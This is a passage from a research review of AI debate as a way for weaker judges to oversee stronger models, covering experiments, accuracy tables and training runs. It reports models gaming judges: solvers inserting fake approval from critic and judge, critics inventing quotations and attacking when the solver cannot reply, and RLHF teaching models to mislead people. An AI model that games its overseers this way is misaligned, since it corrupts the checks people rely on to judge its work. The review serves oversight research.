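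Professional duties bind lawyers even when an opponent wouldn't notice a breach. American lawyers may not knowingly offer false evidence or lie to the court, and they must disclose binding precedent against their client if the other side has missed it. But in an ordinary trial they generally don't have to volunteer facts that hurt their client, which Frankel wanted to change. These rules come close to the economists' assumption that advocates can hide evidence but not falsify it.

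These duties work partly because a lawyer who breaks them can lose their licence, and because judges remember who misled them. An AI debater has no career to lose, but a developer could imitate the penalty by closely auditing a sample of debates and deducting far more reward for a proven lie than a win earns. If auditors check one debate in 50 and catch every lie in it, the penalty has to exceed 50 times what the lie gains. If they catch only half the lies in the debates they check, it has to exceed 100 times the gain. No penalty will deter lies that the auditors can't recognise.

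## Experiments on AI debate with a known right answer

Unlike courts, researchers who test AI debate can count the wrong verdicts, because they choose questions whose answers they already know.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues made the first attempts in 2022, using debates of one and two turns on hard questions about long reading passages. Reading the arguments didn't make people's answers more accurate, as Carro and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper.

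Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later with questions from the same collection. They hid the story from the judge and let experienced debaters argue for as long as the judge wanted, though the judge lost a few points for every extra round. Each turn could contain 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that software had verified. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds (2.7 on average, compared with 4 in consultancies), and judges saw only 3.5% of the story in them.

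When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. When it acted as a consultant, they were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

When skilled people replaced GPT-4 as the arguers, accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy, as supporters of debate would hope. But the rise in debate, from 78% to 84%, was small enough to be due to chance.

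Michael and colleagues also examined the roughly 25 debates that judges decided incorrectly. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use an important piece of evidence. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Greater skill would help honest debaters overlook less evidence, but it would also help liars find better lies. The researchers point out that they couldn't tell how often a liar had missed a winning strategy, because they would have had to think of the strategy themselves and guess whether the judge would fall for it.

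### Plotting accuracy against skill

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill more directly, by plotting judges' accuracy against debaters' Elo ratings. They made the plot in three steps:

1. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some used their first argument, while others had a separate model pick the best of up to 16, or revised their arguments after criticism.
2. The debaters argued against one another, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Their wins and losses gave each one a rating, which is its position along the horizontal axis.
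3. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The share of correct verdicts is its height on the plot.

The points rise from left to right, so debaters that beat other debaters more often also lead the judge to the truth more often when they debate a copy of themselves. Because the two copies are equally skilled, the rise has to come from a larger truth advantage. Under the Elo formula, a truth advantage of 50 points gives 57% accuracy and one of 200 points gives 76%, about the accuracy the AI judge reached with very persuasive debaters.

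| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Some of the rise in the judge's accuracy came from debaters reading better as well as arguing better, since a debater's rating depended mostly on its underlying language model. But accuracy also rose when the judge was a different model from the one that picked the arguments, so the debaters were not just exploiting one model's quirks.

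When people picked the wrong answer, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Honest debaters could therefore still improve, and the plot can't show what happens once they stop missing good quotations.

Picking persuasive arguments had the opposite effect in consultancy, where it helped wrong answers more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones, so arguments for incorrect ones had more room to improve.

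### Why quotations help the honest side

In these experiments, a liar couldn't pass off an invented quotation as real. If the debater defending the wrong answer about Teena had made up a line in which she asks about isotopes during the hike, the quotation tool would have marked it as unverified. The liar had to rely on real lines that looked relevant, and the opponent could quote the lines around them.

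Khan and colleagues say their results hold only for debates with this kind of evidence. Without the tool, a liar could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the text couldn't tell which story was real. They expect useful forms of debate to need something similar, such as experimental data for questions in physics. But a model may also know things from its training that it can't trace to any source.

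The choice of questions also helped the honest side. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Tournament organisers do the opposite, rejecting motions that one side would usually win. The advantage of arguing for the truth is probably larger on such clear questions than on disputed ones in medicine or economics.

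When the text is hidden from the judge, debaters can also help her simply by showing her passages she hasn't seen. Elasky and colleagues note that the benefit of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage herself. This suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her assess it.

### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, programming and logic. Stronger debaters again made the judge more accurate, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found. On questions with no text hidden from the judge, debate was little better than having the judge model answer alone, and it could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

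Elasky and colleagues investigated what determines whether debate helps. One model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a puzzle that required working out how one grid turns into another. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer argued for its solution with no critic.

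They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that always says "correct" gets a poor score even if most solutions are correct. They also examined transcripts to see whether judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
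|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains could be due to chance. In the other three pairings, and only those, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked as often with a critic as without one. The size of the gain also depends on the instructions. A simpler prompt halved the larger Qwen judge's gain to 7.3 points.

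Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions, which is more harmful in training than rejecting correct ones because it rewards bad work. Adding a second consultant didn't have the same effect on the programming problems, so the benefit there seems to have come from the criticism and not just the extra text.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the solution and this statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate. A developer who wants one verdict per solution could therefore save money by leaving out the later rounds. But a reply in the second round decided the debate about Teena.

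The difference probably arises because nobody assigned the critic a side. It could agree with a solution it judged correct, and the proposer had presumably judged its own solution correct too. These experiments show when an independent second opinion helps a weak judge. They are much weaker evidence on whether an honest debater can beat a skilled liar, who would have a reply ready for the first criticism.

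### Do models argue better for what they believe?

When experimenters assign each debater an answer, the debater with the wrong answer usually has to argue against its own view. Its arguments might be weaker for that reason, rather than because false claims are harder to defend. If so, the advantage of arguing for the truth would disappear whenever a model believed something false.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using questions that have no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question several times in different words and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer. The models then debated each other on both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own earlier answers.

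This may be due more to the judge than to the debaters. Over repeated simultaneous debates on the same question, the judge, Haiku, picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku shared the debaters' opinions, as models trained on similar text often do, the sides the debaters believed in would win even if they argued no better for those sides. Ratings by a different model also support this explanation. That model compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, and it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

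The researchers also let models choose a side after telling them about a judge who disagreed with them. The models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did when they knew nothing about the judge. Letting debaters choose their answers, as the original proposal does, could therefore backfire with a prejudiced judge, because both debaters may choose the answer she already favours and then nobody will argue against it.

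### Judges who already have an opinion

People who supervise AI systems will often have prior opinions to overcome, unlike the judges in the story experiments, who had never heard of the characters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Both debaters were copies of GPT-4o and could cite sources.

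Judges with mainstream views could still be wrong. For example, someone who believes masks work might wrongly reject one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Before hearing any arguments, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%.

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 percentage points. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64%. Overall accuracy was 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the difference among sceptics alone could have been due to chance.

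Much of debate's benefit came from helping judges who were already right keep their answer. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had the right one, the judge gave in about 60% of the time. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of all consultancies and 9% of debates.

Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it the background and beliefs of each human participant. These judges were right 77% of the time after debates, and 79% when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, so this knowledge evidently did not reduce accuracy here. But the debaters had only a description of the judge, whereas in training they would see many of its verdicts.

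### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues ran a larger study in 2026, with 507 people and several AI models as judges. To test whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs, they chose ten developments in science and technology that many people know little about, such as exascale computers and images of black holes. For each development, they wrote a true and a false general claim, and ten pairs of more specific claims.

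In one debate, the true claim was that the United States had constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false claim was that it had funded research into such flights and concluded that they weren't viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody had yet built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The debaters had no quotation tool, so the judge had to decide whom to believe about Concorde.

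Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same claim again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Of the 23 people who changed their minds after a debate, 19 switched to the right answer, compared with 16 of 34 after a consultancy. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

This is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but it didn't make them reliable. They started below 50%, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least as well as they did after the debate about 9% of the time. Those who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. A third group read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but this gain could have been chance.

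The AI judges read debates by the same debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. These are the results when the researchers gave the judges no beliefs to adopt:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
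| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were too large to put down to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising with human judges but doubtful with weaker AI models. However, every AI judge in the top half of the table did much better than people, with or without a debate. These AI judges probably knew most of the answers from training, so debate could help them only a little.

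The losses among the small models came from the order of the arguments rather than skilled deception. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27% when it came second, and Llama showed the same pattern. A judge who favours the first speaker can't reward honesty reliably. Developers can test for this bias by showing the judge each debate in both orders. The direction of the bias varies. In the 2025 study by the same group, the judge favoured the second speaker in debates where the speakers took turns.

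To imitate mistaken people, the researchers also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then showed no overall gain from debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 50% to 60%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges to answer from their assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

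Human judges were more often right when they were more confident. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but just over a quarter of the verdicts remained. In the story experiments, verdicts that people gave with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and made up 65% of the total. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but would have to discard many debates. This would stop working if debaters learned to make judges confident in wrong answers.

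### Juries of judges

Since judges make different mistakes, several of them might do better than one. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. Before the debates, 43% of the groups had a majority for the right answer, and afterwards 63% did. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 46% and 65%. Weighted voting was the best rule they tried for people, but it beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72.

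The gain from voting is about what simple probability predicts. If three judges are each right 58% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 62% of the time. Voting helps only if judges are right more than half the time. If each is right only 44% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time. Groups in which most members had started with the false general belief were right 42% of the time.

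Discussion didn't help people either. Of the 127 people who talked the question over for a few minutes in small groups, 80 were right before and 79 after, but their confidence rose. Putting one person in a group with two AI judges made no clear difference.

In the AI panels, discussion sometimes led judges away from the right answer. In some panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers gave most members one belief and the rest the opposite one. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it in 26% of cases, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one in 18%. Panels of seven showed a similar gap. Requiring agreement lowered the share of correct decisions from 49% to 44%, partly because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong.

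Panels that mixed models and personas did better. Minorities that were right gave in less often than those that were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. It isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas caused the improvement.

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels, or that judges assigned a false belief may have been less likely to give it up. The gap in the three-judge panels could also have been chance. The safest conclusion for a developer is that copies of one model make a poor panel, because they share blind spots and tend to go along with the majority. It would be better to use different models and collect their votes before they talk to each other.

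### How skilled were these debaters?

The results of these experiments describe moderately skilled debaters, because none had trained for long against the judge who decided their cases. The researchers mostly told ordinary models to argue for an answer, or picked the best of a few attempts. The human debaters were experienced, but they had only months to learn what works on a judge who can't see the text.

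The models may also have been worse at lying than at arguing in general. Khan and colleagues warn that their debaters had been through RLHF, which encourages honesty, and that debate might work less well with models inclined to deceive. Research outside debate hints at this problem. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that being right gave AI models less of an advantage in persuading people than it gave human persuaders, and suggests that this advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive.

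Picking the best of 16 arguments is also a very short search. Suppose, as before, that one argument in 10,000 hits a blind spot in the judge. A liar who picks from 16 arguments in each of three turns sees 48, and will find one that hits the blind spot in about one debate in 200. That is too rare to affect an accuracy of 76% or 88%. But a training run that rewards the liar for these arguments will make them more common.

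## AI debaters trained to win

Training changes the model after every batch of verdicts, whereas picking the best of 16 arguments leaves it unchanged. If one argument in 10,000 exploits a weakness in the judge, and each round of training doubles the share of such arguments, they make up about a tenth of the model's output after ten rounds and about four fifths after thirteen. Training is therefore the closest available test of very skilled debaters, because it rewards them for exploiting any weakness they happen to find in the judge.

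### Early training runs

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train Claude 2 to win debates. Two copies of the model each wrote one argument about a story that the judge couldn't read, and neither saw the other's argument. Training reinforced the argument the judge preferred and discouraged the other. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the accuracy of a judge given only the questions and possible answers stayed at about 67%.

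Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, notes that the debaters' skill rose by about 100 Elo points alongside this gain, and concludes that the system got better at finding the truth even as dishonest debaters became more effective. But Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on correct answers during the same run, so the two percentages compare an early version of the judge with a later one. For any one version of the judge, more skilled debaters had no strong effect on accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when one debater was more skilled than the other.

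Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, keeping the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. The debater wrote two versions of each speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge was right about 4 percentage points more often than before training. Similarly trained consultants also became more convincing, but the judge got no more accurate with their help.

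The debaters' speeches came to contain nearly twice as many quoted words, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also worked on a judge they had not trained with. The consultants' skills transferred much less well, probably because they had picked up quirks of the judge that trained them. The replies don't seem to have mattered, though. One-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other, led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. The judge was also nearly as accurate with two consultants who never saw each other's arguments (75%, compared with 77% for debate). The experiment is evidence that competition makes a model bring better evidence, but it doesn't show that an opponent can expose a lie.

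Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models without an opponent and tested them on people, who had three minutes to check an answer about a story or ten minutes to check a program. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share of outputs that were correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%.

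However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut most stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The reward model, which stood in for human approval, didn't receive the story at all. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional. When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories and used a newer model in one of the settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

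They didn't repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that training on approval can teach models to mislead. But their result suggests the danger is greatest when a model has no way to find the right answer, because it can still earn reward by sounding convincing.

### A solver and a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on competition mathematics, where the judge could read everything the debaters had read. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, and reasoned privately before it wrote. Each run limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and only had to decide whether the solver's final answer was correct.

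In one comparison run, the judge read the solution with no critic. In another, an answer key replaced the judge, which shows roughly how well the model could do. In the runs with a judge, the researchers used the answer key only to measure performance. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

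Without a critic, the judge's verdicts got steadily less reliable. One late solution dealt with nine letters that a boss adds to a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and had typed letter 8 before lunch. The task was to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed letter 9 arrives after lunch and the secretary types it first. Each of the first seven letters is then either left over or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

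But the secretary may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or may type some older letters before it arrives. If k older letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing these over every possible set of older letters gives 704. The solver had padded its argument with fake approval from the critic and the judge. The judge then repeated the false assumption as fact.

About 90% of solutions contained remarks of this kind by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

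Tricks like this also transfer easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the model that learned from the answer key earned much less reward on new problems, but the model that learned from the judge earned only slightly less. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

With a critic, the solver didn't pick up the same habits, though it still took shortcuts. In one debate it had to find the smallest value that a sum of three positive numbers could have. It derived a condition the sum must meet and assumed the sum could equal the smallest value that met it. The critic, limited to 100 words, explained that at this value an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real one. The judge ruled against the solver.

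| What the solver trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, but that is only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They concede that this figure is overconfident, because they treated several attempts at one problem as independent.

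After the peak, accuracy fell in the run without a critic and held roughly steady in the debates. This matters more than the peak itself, because a developer with no answer key can't see the peak and so can't stop training there. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which drops whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh, also stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

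### What the critic learned

These results depended on the word limits. In the early runs without them, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Even with the limits, the critic was far from an honest reviewer. The standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late training it rarely conceded anything, because conceding brought no reward. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. A prompt asking for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

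The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and holding its replies to under fifty words. The critic relied mostly on bluffing, including inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Giving the solver a rebuttal raised accuracy a good deal, close to the level that debates without a rebuttal had reached under the stronger judge, although the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations.

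In a blog post on the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain why they can tolerate some of this. A developer would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. The critic is meant to act like a highly motivated defence lawyer, and the protocol can still be working if it lies. The comparison is generous, since a real lawyer is not allowed to lie to the court. They are less comfortable with the shouting and the empty claims of catastrophic error, which look to them like judge hacking. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection.

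Word limits also have a drawback, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. A restriction may also push a model from one trick to another. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents and rewarded them using easily computed stand-ins for what AI judges look for. Adding a penalty on format, a common way to discourage gaming, raised the models' rate of verbatim copying from 27% to 99%.

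Another remedy is to change what the critic has to do to win. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method in which the critic names one checkable requirement that the answer probably fails, and an outside validator decides whether the answer fails it, so emphatic language can't help the critic. But the method needs a validator that can be trusted on each requirement, and no such validator exists for many of the tasks that call for debate.

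Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could have done better. They stopped training the solver and rewarded the critic using the answer key. The critic learned to do reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but it improved slowly when it had to lead the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or too hard to change through argument. In both cases, the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than it could persuade the judge, which limits how much training on verdicts can improve it.

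When the researchers matched versions of the solver and critic from different points in the run against each other, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the solver after about 40%. They saw no clear sign of the cycles of forgetting that Irving and colleagues had worried about. So the experiment shows that debate can hold up under sustained training, but only at the level of skill these two players reached.

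### Why similar experiments disagree

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up with less encouraging results. Their solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of their two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. As they had hoped, training with that judge made the solver more accurate than training without a critic, though less accurate than training on the true answers. But in their longer debates, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

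The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates it first agreed with the solver and then attacked in its last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Courts use discovery to prevent this kind of ambush. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest.

It may seem odd that the solver improved while the verdicts got worse. The reason is probably that training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average. Suppose half the attempts are correct:

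| | Score of a correct solution | Score of a wrong solution | Average | Correct solution's lead over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair critic | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Harsh critic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Under the harsh critic, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but these still score better than wrong ones, so the solver learns in the right direction, but more weakly. If the critic won every time, all the scores would be zero and the solver would learn nothing. A developer may therefore tolerate a biased judge if they only want a better solver, but not if they need the verdict itself, for example to decide whether some software is safe to run.

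In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the critic needs training at all. They collected 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then used the judge's scores to calculate what would happen if either player always used its best attempt out of ten or twenty. This cost about $500 a question, so they had only 28.

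On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the critic also pick its best attempt made no measurable difference, but Gould and colleagues call this result inconclusive because the questions may have been too easy or the search too short. Rebuttals helped with programs and grid puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

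| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the debaters improve | Training | Training | Choosing the best of several attempts |
| Tasks | Harder competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programs, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Main restriction | Critiques of up to 150 words | 768 tokens a turn, roughly 550 words | No private reasoning |
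| Result | Verdicts and accuracy held steady | Accuracy rose, but the judge rejected more correct solutions | A critic usually helped, but improving it added little |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with Wells and colleagues to starting ability. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, so it had less mathematics left to learn. Task difficulty also affects what the critic learns. If nine solutions in ten are right, a critic who objects only to real errors will lose about nine debates in ten, and training will push it to invent faults. If a third of the solutions are wrong, it can win much more often by looking for real errors.

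The critic's starting ability relative to the judge's also matters, as Elasky and colleagues found with untrained debaters. When Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, which could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, a critic made little difference to the solver.

Constraints are probably the best-supported explanation, because removing the word limit was enough to make the critic dominate in Kenton and colleagues' own runs. But constraints can't explain everything. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, while it kept rising for Wells and colleagues, perhaps because their critic hadn't yet come to win every debate. They also report only one run of each kind. The experiments differ in models, judges, problems and rules, so it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed.

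The results conflict more sharply on whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues got nearly all the benefit from a critic that never improved, while Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an unchanging critic was no better than none. Both could be right, because a solver that picks the best of twenty attempts has little chance to find what a fixed critic misses, while a solver in training has thousands of chances. Training the critic would then help only when the solver is heavily optimized, as Gould and colleagues suspect. In another preliminary run, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, as Dharmakīrti's rules did, and this was also no better than having no critic.

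Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or only lead to subtler tricks. Rules taken from the theory may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a prover-estimator debate and report misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

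### Questions without an answer key

These researchers could see what was going wrong because their mathematics problems had an answer key. In the run without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solutions got worse, and the researchers could tell only by checking the key. They also used it to learn that debates needed word limits and that limits of 50 to 150 words worked. A developer training a model to write research reports would see only the scores. They could copy the settings that worked for mathematics, but a report on two weeks of work may contain errors that no critic can explain in 150 words.

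Kenton and colleagues propose using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, in place of the answer key. This model would catch mistakes the judge makes because it is weaker, but not mistakes that both models share. Wells and colleagues mention occasionally checking the judge on questions with known answers. This works only if the judge fails on those questions in the same way as on the rest, and a debater may well learn tricks that work only on questions whose answers are a matter of judgement.

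The judge in these experiments could also solve about two thirds of the problems unaided, so it often had a correct calculation of its own to compare with a wrong solution. It has no such calculation for open-ended research or a conflict between values, where Kenton and colleagues expect plausible or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones.

The researchers also told the solver to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. It obeyed at first, but during training it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. This was probably because being right was the easiest way for this model to win on these problems. On a task where honest work is harder than faking it, the same training could teach the solver to fake it.
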